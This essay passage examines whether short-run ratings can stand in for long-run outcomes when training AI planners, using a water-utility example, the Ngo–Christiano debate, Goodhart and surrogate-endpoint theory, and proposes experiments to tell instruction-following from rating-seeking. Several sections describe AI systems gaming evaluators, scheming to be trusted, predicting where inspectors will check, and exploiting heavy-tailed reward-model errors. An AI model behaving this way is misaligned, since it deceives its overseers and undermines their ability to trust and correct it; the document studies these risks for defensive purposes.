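A bad motive does less damage if someone discovers it in time. Ngo distinguished *type one measurements*, which provide the feedback for training and must be cheap because training needs so many of them, from *type two measurements*, which people can use to judge whether a deployed system is doing a good job. A deployed system needs far fewer evaluations, so people can spend much more on each. They can also wait longer for the results before deciding whether to keep using the system.

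At the utility, the engineer's morning rating and the evening meter readings are type one measurements. Digging up a sample of mains after five years is a type two measurement. Ngo expected the most powerful AI systems to attract far more scrutiny than one team digging up mains, perhaps from whole academic disciplines, with thousands of people studying the systems' effects for years. He argued that if the planner had never trained on such investigations, it would not have learned to game them, even if it had learned to game the engineer.

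Another participant restated the disagreement as whether type two measurements are closer to type one measurements or to what people really want. In the first case, passing them shows little beyond success in training, while in the second it is reassuring. The participant suggested that a type two measurement might cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a type one, which would leave room for it to be much better.

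Christiano expected a smaller gap because developers will use type two measurements to guide training. They will try several training methods and keep those that produce models that do well on these measurements. They can also train a model to predict the results and use its predictions as a reward, which takes fewer resources than measuring each time. He thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, which would let them train even on year-long outcomes without waiting a year for each.

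That figure was an estimate, and the examples would have limits. Most would be plans that people had made, and the planner may propose plans unlike any of them. Each record would also include only the outcome that somebody had measured. For example, a file of 10,000 annual maintenance budgets from many utilities would show which budgets led to bursts within the year, but a budget that led to a burst later, under the next manager, would count as a success.

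Ngo called long-term trial and error a very weak force, because people get most of their results from deliberate design and from experiments that take days or weeks. Suppose the town tries eight planners a year for five years and each year keeps the one with the best long-term record as the basis for the next eight. Each choice among eight supplies at most three bits of information, so five years supply at most fifteen, which is far too few to teach a planner how to manage pipes.

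Fifteen bits may still be enough to change what a model aims at, since they can pick out one option among 32,768. Christiano suspected that the remaining step would be tiny for a model that already knew everything it needed about the world. Training would then only have to select a motive. So slow selection could be too weak to build a rating-seeker from nothing but strong enough to favour one already among the candidates. Ngo's protection works best when developers design a planner without consulting the type two results. The more they use those results to choose between planners, the less they can learn from a good result about the planner they chose.

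### From a week to a century

Christiano also argued that the step from type one to type two would be short on a logarithmic scale, where each unit is a tenfold increase in time. If gradient descent can handle everything from one second to one month, he said, then training has already covered six orders of magnitude, and going on to two years adds only one more. His arithmetic is about right. The number of orders of magnitude between two lengths of time *a* and *b* is log₁₀(*b*/*a*), which gives the following values for his steps and for the utility's step from daily pumping to ten-year maintenance.

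| From | To | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| one second | one month | about 2.6 million | 6.4 |
| one month | two years | 24 | 1.4 |
| one week | one year | 52 | 1.7 |
| one year | 100 years | 100 | 2.0 |
| one day | ten years | about 3,650 | 3.6 |

This helps the utility less than it helps Christiano's example, since a planner trained on one-day results still has 3.6 orders of magnitude to cover. On this scale, every tenfold increase also counts as equally hard, which Ngo disputed when he said that longer tasks are different tasks. Evidence is scarcer for longer tasks, too. A year can fit more than 31 million consecutive one-second trials but only twelve one-month trials, and it is too short for a two-year trial. Running trials in parallel or in simulation provides more evidence, as long as the simulation includes whatever makes long plans fail.

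Christiano did not think that a short step guaranteed success. He imagined a case where type one feedback was people's evaluations after one week, type two feedback was their evaluations after one year, and what people really cared about was their evaluation after 100 years. He considered this much better than the real situation, because all three are the same kind of judgement made at different times. In reality, he thought, type one and type two measurements would be similar in kind, but what people really want is different from both, and nobody can even define it cleanly. Even in the easier case, he saw a significant probability of getting systems that did well for a year but not indefinitely. Developers could make this more likely by selecting for success at two years and training on a little two-year data.

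His doubt looks reasonable given the table. Developers can test the step from a week to a year by waiting a year, and can reject the systems that fail. The step from a year to a century is only slightly longer, but they would have to wait a century before they could reject the systems that fail it.

Ngo found it hard to think about whether a system would stay aligned indefinitely, and preferred to ask whether one that generalized from a week to a year would become misaligned enough to cause a disaster. He thought a system used mainly for separate tasks would need to be badly misaligned to carry out a systematic plan to deceive people. If it did well after a year with only a week's training, he thought the likely explanations were that the developers had found a training procedure that worked at longer horizons or that the system was deceptively aligned. He didn't think slow trial and error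 would have taught it to seek high one-year ratings. He also thought that the more the later evaluation differs from training, the fewer motives do well on both and still go against what people want.

Christiano argued in reply to this kind of reassurance that both of the bad outcomes he worried about look good over long horizons. A rating-seeker tries to make its long-run results look good to whoever will evaluate them. A system that seeks influence for other purposes also has reason to look good, because people remove systems that don't. So developers cannot train directly for the good generalization or find out by testing which methods produce it.

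The difficulty is easy to express in terms of odds. Let *F* be the hypothesis that the planner follows instructions, *R* the hypothesis that it seeks ratings, and *pass* a good result on the one-year evaluation:

P(*F* | *pass*) / P(*R* | *pass*) = [P(*pass* | *F*) / P(*pass* | *R*)] × [P(*F*) / P(*R*)]

If both kinds of planner nearly always pass, the first ratio on the right is close to one, and a pass should hardly change the town's opinion. If the rating-seeker passes only a third as often, a pass triples the odds that the planner follows instructions.

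Christiano's point is therefore strongest for planners that can satisfy their evaluators without doing what the evaluators wanted. Less capable planners will sometimes try this and fail. For example, a planner that neglects old mains while keeping the figures attractive can fool an engineer who reads only the figures, but to fool inspectors who dig up the mains, it has to predict where they will dig. Ngo's thousands of investigators would catch many failures of this sort, but they offer much less assurance about a planner that understands the investigation better than they do.

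The two disagreed less about the overall odds than their arguments suggest. Christiano said he often took the optimistic side, arguing that people who really tried would have at least a 25% or 50% chance of getting some benign generalization. Against optimists, he argued that the chance was at most 50% or 75%. He was also more hopeful about a series of small steps, in which each system helps train a slightly more capable one, than about going straight to unlimited horizons.

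### Long training and long aims

Developers can train an AI for long-term tasks in two ways, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes in his report on AI systems that scheme against their developers. They can train on long *episodes*, where an episode is the period of activity over which training rewards the system for results. Or they can train on short episodes and try to get a system that still optimizes over long periods.

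If the town used year-long episodes, the planner would run the network, real or simulated, for a year, and a burst in December would lower the reward for a decision made in January. Training could then correct a planner that maintained the network for eleven months and neglected it in the twelfth. Year-long episodes are slow and expensive, and a burst in the second year would still not affect the reward. But within the year, the period the planner's goal covers is the same as the period training can correct.

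If the planner were trained on one-day episodes, like the pump scheduler described earlier, the town would have to hope that it came to care about what happened after each day's reward was settled. As long as the planner behaved well each day, training could not directly correct it for having the wrong goal for ten years from now. Carlsmith worries that a goal reaching beyond the episode also gives a system a reason to scheme. A planner whose aim for the next decade differs from the town's might gain by behaving well today in order to be trusted next year, while one that cares only about today's reward gains nothing by doing so.

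Rating a ten-year plan on the morning the planner proposes it is still short-horizon training, because the episode ends when the engineer gives her rating. The planner could satisfy her without caring about any later date. It would then have no reason of its own to conspire, or to mind if the main burst in year six. To get a planner that does mind, the developers have to give it some aim that extends to year six, and they will have only short-run evidence about whether it is the right aim. Much of the Ngo–Christiano exchange is about this step. "Seek high ratings" can mean seeking the rating given that morning or the rating people will give after they see the results, and one-day training hardly distinguishes the two. Christiano noted a similar ambiguity about whether a rating-seeker would care about the number that enters the training process, the data set that contains it, or the sensors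 that supply the data.

### Choices that short tasks never pose

All of this assumes that the planner already has a motive that will become visible when the tasks get longer. One sceptic about current alignment methods argued in 2025 that some preferences cannot appear until a system can do the longer task. He gave the example of an AI that can write a paragraph but not a book. Its developers may succeed in giving it a pleasant style, but they cannot observe how it likes to develop characters, because a paragraph is too short to develop any. When a later version writes books, the methods that shaped its style may turn out to have had no effect on how it develops characters.

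He made the same argument about plans. A chatbot can draft a sensible business strategy, but while it has no part in carrying the strategy out, its advice is weak evidence of how it would run the business. Someone in charge of a months-long project has to allocate money, trade one person's interests against another's, and decide what to do when the plan stops working. A system in charge could also announce one plan and carry out another, which can't happen when it only gives advice. He proposed describing alignment methods by their depth, so that a method might be good for tasks of up to two hours and unproven beyond that. He expected fairly reliable evidence only once systems could complete tasks that take a person a month.

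A reader objected that one could ask the paragraph-writing AI what it thinks of a book. The sceptic replied that even an honest answer might poorly predict what the AI would do if it could write one. The reply has some force, since people also have trouble predicting how they would behave in a job they have never held. But the answers would still be useful, because a system that understood books well enough to criticize them would presumably reveal some of its preferences in doing so.

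The argument concerns task length, though, and a planner that can only fill in a daily maintenance list already makes choices with consequences years later. The town can study how the planner weighs today's savings against a possible burst in ten years, even if the planner can't yet run a month-long project. The argument is stronger for choices that depend on a long series of earlier ones, such as whether to admit in the ninth month that a decision made in the first was a mistake. A set of one-day tasks won't include that choice unless someone deliberately constructs it.

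Task length is also an uncertain guide to how independently a system can act. METR (2026), which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, notes that its test tasks are all self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months require collaboration. A "three-year time horizon" could mean that a system can do a three-year project with the usual amount of feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR calls speculation about horizons of months or years fraught, partly because reasonable ways of extrapolating its results can give quite different trends.

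A project with a weekly review is partly a series of one-week plans, and the reviewer can correct each one before approving the next. If the planner works alone for three years, it will face choices that nobody has seen it make. Success in one arrangement would therefore be limited evidence about the planner's motive in the other, even if the projects were the same length.

The sceptic saw one hopeful possibility. AI systems might become capable of months-long work in a relatively safe field, such as medical research, before they could do it in fields like AI development or politics. People could then see whether a system running a research programme put patients, revenue or its own control of the organization first. He doubted that developers would wait for the results, since AI development is the field they most want to automate. He also acknowledged that a system could behave well there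 to be trusted elsewhere.

### Telling the motives apart

To distinguish instruction-following from rating-seeking, evaluators need cases in which the two lead to different actions. Success on ordinary tasks is not enough, however long the tasks are. The most direct test is a situation in which doing what people asked would earn a lower rating, and the planner can tell that it would. Suppose the engineer asks for an honest list of mains at risk, and the planner has evidence that her favourite new pipe is corroding. She has marked down every earlier report that criticized it. An instruction-follower includes the pipe and a rating-seeker leaves it out. If the planner does not know about her habit, it includes the pipe under either motive, and the test cannot distinguish them.

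The experimenters must know the true state of the pipe, or they will be as easy to fool as she is. They must also repeat the test in different forms, because a planner could learn "always report corrosion" as a rule for scoring well on such tests. Once developers reward the planner for passing, the test becomes a type one measurement.

Another approach is to remove the rating. Christiano remarked that a deployed system might be able to confirm that no training process was still holding it accountable, and that some rating-seekers would then have no clear goal in a situation unlike any in training. An instruction-follower would still have its instructions. A sudden decline in behaviour would therefore be strong evidence of rating-seeking. Continued good behaviour would be only weak evidence of instruction-following, because a rating-seeker might carry on as before, out of something like habit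 or by imagining what a rater would have said.

Ngo's hope that obedience comes first suggests a different experiment. Developers save copies of a model at many points during training, and could test these copies to find when the model starts to exploit its raters' particular mistakes. If it did so almost as soon as it could follow instructions, his argument from the order of learning would fail. If copies kept reporting unwelcome facts long after they could predict which facts would lower their ratings, his argument would be much stronger. Researchers could run this experiment on short tasks, where they know the right answers, but they would still have to show that the same motive governed longer plans.

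The utility could also keep one type two measurement out of both training and the choice between planners. Each year it might pick a few mains at random, dig them up, and compare their condition with that of the mains the planner expected someone to inspect. A planner that follows instructions has no reason to treat the two groups differently beyond what the town asked for. One that works for ratings will tend to spend its effort where it expects people to look. The comparison could show a difference after two or three years, well before the worst main burst, but only if the planner did not learn of the random checks. If it did, a planner that works for ratings would have to maintain every main that might be picked, and the town would benefit for as long as the checks continued.

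## Conditions under which short-run judgements can stand in for long-run ones

A planner whose only goal is to follow instructions and a supervisor who reports everything she knows can still ruin a water network if her daily judgements don't add up to a sound judgement of the decade. Decision theory and statistics give fairly exact conditions under which daily judgements do add up, and small numerical examples are enough to work through them.

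### Adding days up

Let *s* be the state of the network one morning, meaning everything about it that affects what can happen later, such as the tank levels, the condition of the mains and the repair budget. A plan *a* produces a result *r*(*s*, *a*) by evening and leaves the network in a new state *s′*. The value of the plan is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*V*(*s′*)

Here *V*(*s′*) is the value of everything that follows from *s′*. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much tomorrow counts relative to today. When outcomes depend on chance, the terms are averages. The equation is recursive because *V*(*s′*) is tomorrow's result plus the discounted value of the state at the end of tomorrow, and so on for as long as the network runs.

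The supervisor can therefore judge a day on its own only if she correctly values the state of the network at the end of it. To choose between two plans for the day, she needs to know the difference in value between the states they would produce.

Suppose, with no discounting, that skipping a day's maintenance saves 1 unit that day and adds 3 units to a repair bill that arrives after the year is over. The planner skips maintenance every day. A supervisor who sees only the savings scores the year at 365 × 1 = +365, but its true value is 365 × (1 − 3) = −730. A supervisor who also values the condition of the pipes subtracts 3 each day for their deterioration. She scores each day 1 − 3 = −2, so her scores for the year add up to the true value of −730.

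She judges the year correctly by looking at only one day at a time. Each of her scores is the day's result plus the change in the network's value, *r* + *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*). When she adds the scores, the value of each evening's state cancels against the same value the next morning, leaving the year's savings plus the total change in the network's value, 365 − 1,095.

Her estimate of the repair cost can be inaccurate and still give the right decision, as long as it is above 1 unit per skipped day. If she estimates 1.5 units, she values a year of skipped days at −182.5, which is far from the true value, but she still rejects every one. If she estimates 0.5, she approves all 365.

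Christiano's idea that a system might chain one-day forecasts into a decade is sound, provided that the forecasts include the condition of the pipes and the system values that condition correctly. But the evening meter readings test only *r*, not *V*. If one supervisor counts a skipped day as a loss of 3 units and another counts it as a loss of 0.5, both can predict every evening's readings equally well, so years of daily feedback would not show which of them is right.

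### How daily errors build up

Nobody's valuation is exact. Suppose that what the supervisor thinks the network is worth each morning differs by at most ε from the day's result plus the discounted value she puts on the next state. Let *E* be her largest error about the true value of any state. Her error today can't exceed the daily discrepancy plus her discounted error about tomorrow's state, so *E* ≤ ε + γ*E*, and therefore

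*E* ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

The total error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the daily error, or 100 times when γ = 0.99 and 1,000 times when γ = 0.999. This multiplier is roughly the number of days the supervisor cares about, so it is about 3,650 for a supervisor who cares about ten years.

This is a worst case, in which every error is in the same direction. Over one year without discounting, 365 such errors of size ε add up to 365ε. If the errors are independent, average zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of ε, most of them cancel, and the typical error in the total is √365 × ε, or about 19ε.

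Real errors will usually be partly correlated. If the typical error for one day is ε and any two days' errors have correlation ρ, the typical error in the year's total is ε√(365(1 + 364ρ)). A correlation of 0.01, too small to notice from one day to the next, raises it from 19ε to 41ε, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 117ε. Judgements about slow processes are likely to have correlated errors, because a supervisor who doesn't know that road salt corrodes pipes will overlook the corrosion every day.

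Training favours plans that the supervisor overrates, so it also biases her errors upward, even if they start out balanced. The planner seldom proposes plans she underrates, so her errors may average zero over all the plans it could have proposed but still be positive, day after day, over those it did propose.

### Choosing the best-rated plan

The size of the push is easy to calculate in a simple case. A supervisor rates 100 plans and picks the one with the highest rating. The plans' true values *V* are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Her rating of each plan is *U* = *V* + *X*, where the error *X* is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and independent of *V*.

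The ratings then have standard deviation √(1 + σ²). The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning rating averages 2.51√(1 + σ²). True value accounts for 1 part of the ratings' variance of 1 + σ², so a plan with rating *U* has an average true value of *U*/(1 + σ²). Putting these together, the chosen plan has

average true value = 2.51 / √(1 + σ²)

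average overrating = 2.51σ² / √(1 + σ²)

| Spread of rating errors (σ) | Average rating of the chosen plan | Average true value | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.56 | 2.46 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

With an error spread of 0.2, the supervisor gets nearly all the available value. With a spread of 2, she still does better than the 0 she would get by picking at random, but four-fifths of the winning rating is error. Her results depend on how large her errors are compared with the real differences between plans. Ten-year plans are harder to rate than one-day plans, but they may also differ more in value, so a longer horizon does not necessarily move her down the table.

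Her ratings are unbiased in every row. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that even with unbiased estimates, someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate. In their illustration, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, revised some of their simulated figures but confirmed that the shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

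Now suppose the planner chooses from 100 plans every day for a year, ignoring effects on later days. With an error spread of 0.2, independent errors would typically put the year's total off by about 4 units if there were no selection. With selection, the supervisor overrates the year by about 36 units on a true value of roughly 900, an error a town could tolerate. With a spread of 2, she overrates it by about 1,640 units, and the true value is only about 410.

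A supervisor who knows how large her errors are can correct each rating by dividing it by 1 + σ². If the errors are equally large for every plan, this gives her a better estimate of each plan's value but leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction affects her choice when she understands some plans better than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 plans are familiar, with an error spread of 0.2, and 50 are unfamiliar, with a spread of 2, and both groups are equally good on average. The best-rated unfamiliar plan gets an uncorrected rating of about 5.0 and the best-rated familiar one about 2.3, so she nearly always picks the unfamiliar plan if she doesn't correct the ratings. On average, the true value of that plan is about 1.0, compared with about 2.2 for the best-rated familiar plan.

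A planner that searches for plans its supervisor will approve will tend to favour the kinds she understands least. To correct for this, she would have to know the spread of her errors on unfamiliar plans. She can learn that only from outcomes, and she has hardly any for ten-year plans.

The calculation also assumes that errors are unrelated to true value. The postponed inspection violates this assumption, because not spending money on the pipe makes the plan look good and also makes it bad. If errors and true values have correlation ρ, a plan with rating *U* has an average true value of *U*(1 + ρσ)/(1 + σ² + 2ρσ), which is negative for high ratings when ρσ is below −1. With σ = 2 and ρ = −0.6, the best-rated of 100 plans is worth about −0.31 on average, whereas a plan the town picked at random would be worth 0 on average.

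### Rare, very large errors

More searching still helps when errors are normally distributed. With an error spread of 2, searching 10,000 plans instead of 100 raises the winner's average true value from 1.12 to 1.72, although it also raises the overrating from 4.49 to 6.89.

Occasional blunders can reverse this, so that choosing from more plans gives a worse result. Suppose the supervisor's errors usually have a spread of 0.2, but in one plan in a thousand, regardless of its quality, she misses something so important that she overrates it by another 20 units. A pool of 100 plans probably contains no such plan, and the plan she rates highest is worth about 2.2 on average. A pool of 10,000 contains about ten, and she almost always rates one of them highest, which lowers the average value of her top choice to about 1.5.

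The blunders in this example are all the same size, so an even larger search would eventually find excellent plans among them. With *heavy-tailed* errors, a larger search can always turn up a bigger blunder. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, it is usually because one of them is enormous. With normal errors, by contrast, a very high rating usually reflects both a good plan and an error in its favour.

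*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a supervisor who accepts only plans rated above some threshold, where the rating errors are independent of true value. It proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed and true values have sufficiently thinner tails, the average true value of accepted plans approaches the average for all plans as the threshold rises. If instead the errors have thin enough tails, as normally distributed errors do, and there is no limit to how good a plan can be, the average true value of accepted plans grows without limit.

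They also examine a common safeguard, which is to penalize a language model trained on ratings for moving far from its starting behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. If the rating errors are heavy-tailed, the model can still get an arbitrarily high average rating while staying arbitrarily close to its starting behaviour, by producing a hugely overrated output on rare occasions. For example, an output overrated by a million units, produced once in 100,000 tries, adds 10 to the average rating and hardly changes the model's overall behaviour.

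The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested gave some reassurance. One scored 16,000 chatbot texts, and its scores looked approximately normal, which suggests but does not prove that its errors are thin-tailed. But the researchers concede that the independence their favourable result requires seems not to hold in practice. Chatbot text is also a poor guide to water mains, where one overlooked failure can cost more than years of good decisions saved. Capping the ratings would prevent the runaway scores, as the researchers point out, but would not limit the harm that an approved plan can do.

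### Early measurements as substitutes

Instead of trusting her own forecast, a supervisor might look for an early measurement that reliably predicts the late outcome. Medical researchers have long used such *surrogates* to shorten trials, for example by measuring whether a tumour shrinks when they care about whether the patient lives. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict condition for using the word. A test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. He turned this into a working criterion:

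λ(*t*; *S*, *x*) = λ(*t*; *S*)

The left side is the rate at which patients on treatment *x* die at time *t*, given the history *S* of the surrogate up to then. The right side leaves the treatment out. Once a doctor knows how the surrogate has developed, learning which treatment the patient received must tell her nothing more about the risk of death. The surrogate must also have some bearing on that risk. (Molenberghs (2002) notes that the working criteria match the definition exactly only for outcomes with two values.)

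One of Prentice's examples shows how demanding the criterion is. Researchers comparing breast-screening programmes might count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. To meet the criterion, women without such a diagnosis must face the same risk of dying from breast cancer in every programme, so the definition of "advanced" has to cover nearly every dangerous tumour. Women with the diagnosis must also face the same risk in every programme, so the definition has to be narrow enough that having been screened no longer affects their risk. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

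In the utility example, the plans are the treatments, and this evening's meter readings are the candidate surrogate. The readings fail the criterion for the postponed inspection, because two networks with identical readings have different chances of a burst if only one has had its main inspected. A survey of the pipe wall might meet the criterion. The criterion requires a measurement to include everything about the plan that matters later, which is also what the value equation requires of the state *s′*.

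Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might work as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but would probably be useless for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, if a measurement ranks pumping schedules correctly, that is not yet evidence that it can rank maintenance plans.

### The surrogate index

Often nobody has early and late results for the same treatment. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine two sets of records instead. The first comes from an experiment and contains each person's treatment status and early results. The second is older and contains early and late results for other people, but not their treatment status. The analyst uses the older set to learn how early results predict the late outcome, then predicts that outcome for everyone in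 the experiment. This prediction is called the surrogate index, and the analyst compares its average for treated and untreated people.

Let *W* be the treatment, *S* the early results, *Y* the late outcome, *X* what the analyst knew about each person beforehand, and *P* the set of records the person comes from. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given". The method needs three assumptions:

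- *Unconfoundedness*: *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) | *X* in the experiment, where *Y*(1) and *S*(1) are a person's results with the treatment and *Y*(0) and *S*(0) the results without it. Randomization guarantees this.
- *Surrogacy*: *W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X* in the experiment. This is Prentice's condition, that the treatment adds no information about the late outcome once the early results are known.
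- *Comparability*: *P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*. The same early results must predict the same late outcome in both sets of records, and every combination of early results in the experiment must be one that could also turn up in the older set.

To test the method, Athey and colleagues used GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. They set aside the late results of the randomized trial in Riverside, which had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 outside it. They then used data on 13,725 people at three other sites to learn how employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the early quarters predicted average employment over nine years. With this relationship they estimated the programme's nine-year effect in Riverside, which they knew from the withheld results to be 6.4 percentage points.

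| Quarters of early results | Effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme helped people a great deal at first, and then its effect faded. The effect after six quarters was almost twice the lasting effect, while the index's estimate was within half a point of it. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), on online experiments in industry, describes a cruder fix, multiplying the early effect by a conversion factor. In Riverside the right factor after six quarters was about 0.55, which can't be worked out from the early effect alone.

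The test is a little easier than it looks because the nine-year average includes the six quarters the analyst has already seen. The forecast is still good over the remaining thirty quarters, where the index implies an effect of about 5.0 points and the true figure is about 5.3.

Athey and colleagues had the long-run results, so they could check the assumptions. With six quarters of data, surrogacy appeared to hold, since knowing who had been in the programme added almost nothing to the prediction. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside did about 1.1 points worse in the long run than people elsewhere with the same early results. This did not distort the estimate of the programme's effect, because an error that is the same for treated and untreated people cancels when the analyst subtracts one average from the other. A supervisor who compares two plans will likewise get the difference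 between them right if she misjudges both by the same amount.

In ordinary use, the late results are still years away, so the data cannot test the three assumptions that provide nearly all the precision. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data would place the effect anywhere between −18.6 and +12.4 points, and without comparability between −7.6 and +19.4. For an outcome with no upper or lower limit, dropping either assumption would mean that no effect size could be ruled out. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of surrogate indices that have matched known long-run results, each for a particular kind of programme. Their success in Riverside is one entry in such a library, but it concerns a programme that people designed to get participants into work, not one selected from thousands for having the best six-quarter figures.

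### When the early measure improves and more people die

The best-known case of a short-run measure failing to stand in for a long-run outcome comes from heart medicine. Ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat, are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart complications, and by the late 1980s doctors had three drugs that suppressed them. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, report that more than 200,000 people a year came to take these drugs in the United States, although no trial had yet shown that suppressing the arrhythmias saved lives.

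The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested the drugs on people who had had a heart attack. It randomly assigned only patients whose arrhythmia the drugs had suppressed, so everyone in the comparison had already passed the early test. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking two of the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

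Arrhythmia did correlate with death, but the drugs evidently also affected survival in some other way, which the investigators could not identify, and the harm outweighed any benefit from suppressing the arrhythmia. Fleming and DeMets consider such unintended effects the most important reason why surrogates fail. They also show that the same measure can be misleading for one group of treatments but not for another. In 50 trials of various ways to lower cholesterol, cholesterol fell by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. A later drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. A doctor who knew only that a treatment lowered cholesterol could not have predicted its effect on total deaths.

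### Which assumption a planner breaks

A planner that optimises the early measure mainly threatens surrogacy. Suppose records from many towns show that those with ten fewer leak reports a year tend to have two fewer burst mains over the next decade. One plan cuts reports by ten by repairing joints. Another cuts them by ten by making the complaints line so tedious that people hang up. The index predicts two fewer bursts under both plans. But surrogacy fails, because among networks with the same number of reports, knowing which plan the town followed still helps a great deal in predicting bursts. Making the complaints line tedious is also cheaper than repairing joints, so a planner that searches for the cheapest way to reduce reports will find it.

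Athey and colleagues describe the same problem with advertisements. Clicks may predict purchases well while the advertisements are informative, but stop predicting them when someone introduces clickbait. They recommend combining several early measures, such as clicks and time spent on the website, because a treatment that inflates one may not inflate the other. At the utility, the engineer could combine leak reports with the flow at three in the morning, when nearly all the water leaving the tanks is lost to leaks. This makes the evaluation harder to game, though a planner rewarded for both measures has a reason to look for plans that improve them without improving the pipes.

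New kinds of plans mainly threaten comparability, which is where distribution shift enters the theory. Suppose the town is choosing between two ways of laying plastic pipe but only has records for iron. Leak reports may predict bursts equally well under both plans, so surrogacy holds. But if plastic tends to fail suddenly, with few small leaks beforehand, the prediction learned from iron is wrong for both. The condition on early results can fail too. If a new plan reduces leak reports below the level of any town in the records, the index can only extrapolate. Randomizing which districts get which plan would secure unconfoundedness but neither of the other assumptions.

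Surrogacy can fail even when nobody games the early results and the plan's whole effect passes through them. Rich towns may have both fewer leak reports and better pipes because they can afford good maintenance. A plan that reduces reports does not make a poor town rich, so the index overestimates the plan's benefit. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a hidden common cause of this kind leads to overestimates. Such a cause can even produce a *surrogate paradox*, in which, for example, a change to an online service increases short-run engagement but reduces the number of users who stay.

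Optimising an early measure can still work if the measure is good enough. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers a company should target, and judged them by revenue after 18 months. Choosing customers to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, but choosing them by a surrogate index did better. From the second month on, the index's estimates also matched the realised 18-month effect. However, choosing whom to target leaves far less room to exploit an error in the measure than designing a ten-year maintenance programme does.

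### What a demonstration of transfer must show

Anyone who proposes to rely on a supervisor's approval of long-term plans because of her record on short-term ones should be able to show four things.

1. **She values end states correctly.** Testers can give her pairs of networks with the same meter readings this evening and pipes in different condition. She has to see which is worth more, and price the difference closely enough to make the right decision. In the maintenance example, any price above 1 unit per skipped day would do.

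2. **The evidence covers the new kinds of plan.** The test cases have to include choices that daily schedules never pose, such as whether to repair a main or replace it. The testers should report the results separately for each kind of plan, so that a good average on pumping does not hide poor judgement about replacement.

3. **She is accurate on the plans that win her approval.** In the selection example with an error spread of 2, a test on randomly drawn plans would find an average error of zero, and the plan she actually picks would still be overrated by 4.49. Testers therefore have to follow up the winning plans, after the planner has trained on her ratings and with as much searching as it will do in service.

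4. **Her judgement holds up on a longer horizon that nobody has used.** Developers might train and choose their methods using outcomes up to one year, have her rate plans in advance, and then compare her ratings with three-year outcomes that they had kept out of every earlier decision. Athey and colleagues did something similar when they set aside Riverside's late results. A pass would support relying on her for three-year plans. For ten-year plans, someone would still have to argue that nothing important starts to matter between the third year and the tenth, and a pipe that takes eight years to corrode through is an obvious counterexample.

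## Methods for extending a supervisor's reach

An engineer who can't show those four things on her own might manage it with help. Without help, she faces the choice Christiano described on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in which an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them. Researchers have proposed making the plan easier to judge, limiting the planner's goals, or limiting how far ahead anyone has to trust it.

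### Splitting the question up

The question of whether postponing this inspection will turn out well over ten years is too big for the engineer to answer directly. Assistants could split it into smaller questions, such as how thick the pipe wall is now, how fast pipes of this type corrode in this soil, and how many households would lose water, and for how long, if the main burst. They can keep splitting these until the engineer can answer each piece from a laboratory report, a map or a price list and combine the answers.

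Christiano's *iterated amplification* trains an AI to do this. Let *H* be a person and *M*₀ a model that has learned to answer simple questions as she would. *H* splits a hard question among several copies of *M*₀ and combines their answers. Developers then train a second model, *M*₁, to give the combined answer directly, and *H* uses copies of *M*₁ to answer still harder questions. In general, *M*ₖ₊₁ learns to imitate *H* working with copies of *M*ₖ. If every question splits into ten, *M*₄ learns to answer questions that break down into 10,000 simple ones, although *H* never combines more than ten answers at a time.

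In 2021, OpenAI used a similar method to train a version of GPT-3 to summarize whole books. The model summarized short passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. Someone judging a single step had to read only the text that went into it. People who had read the books judged about 5% of the final summaries to be as good as human-written ones.

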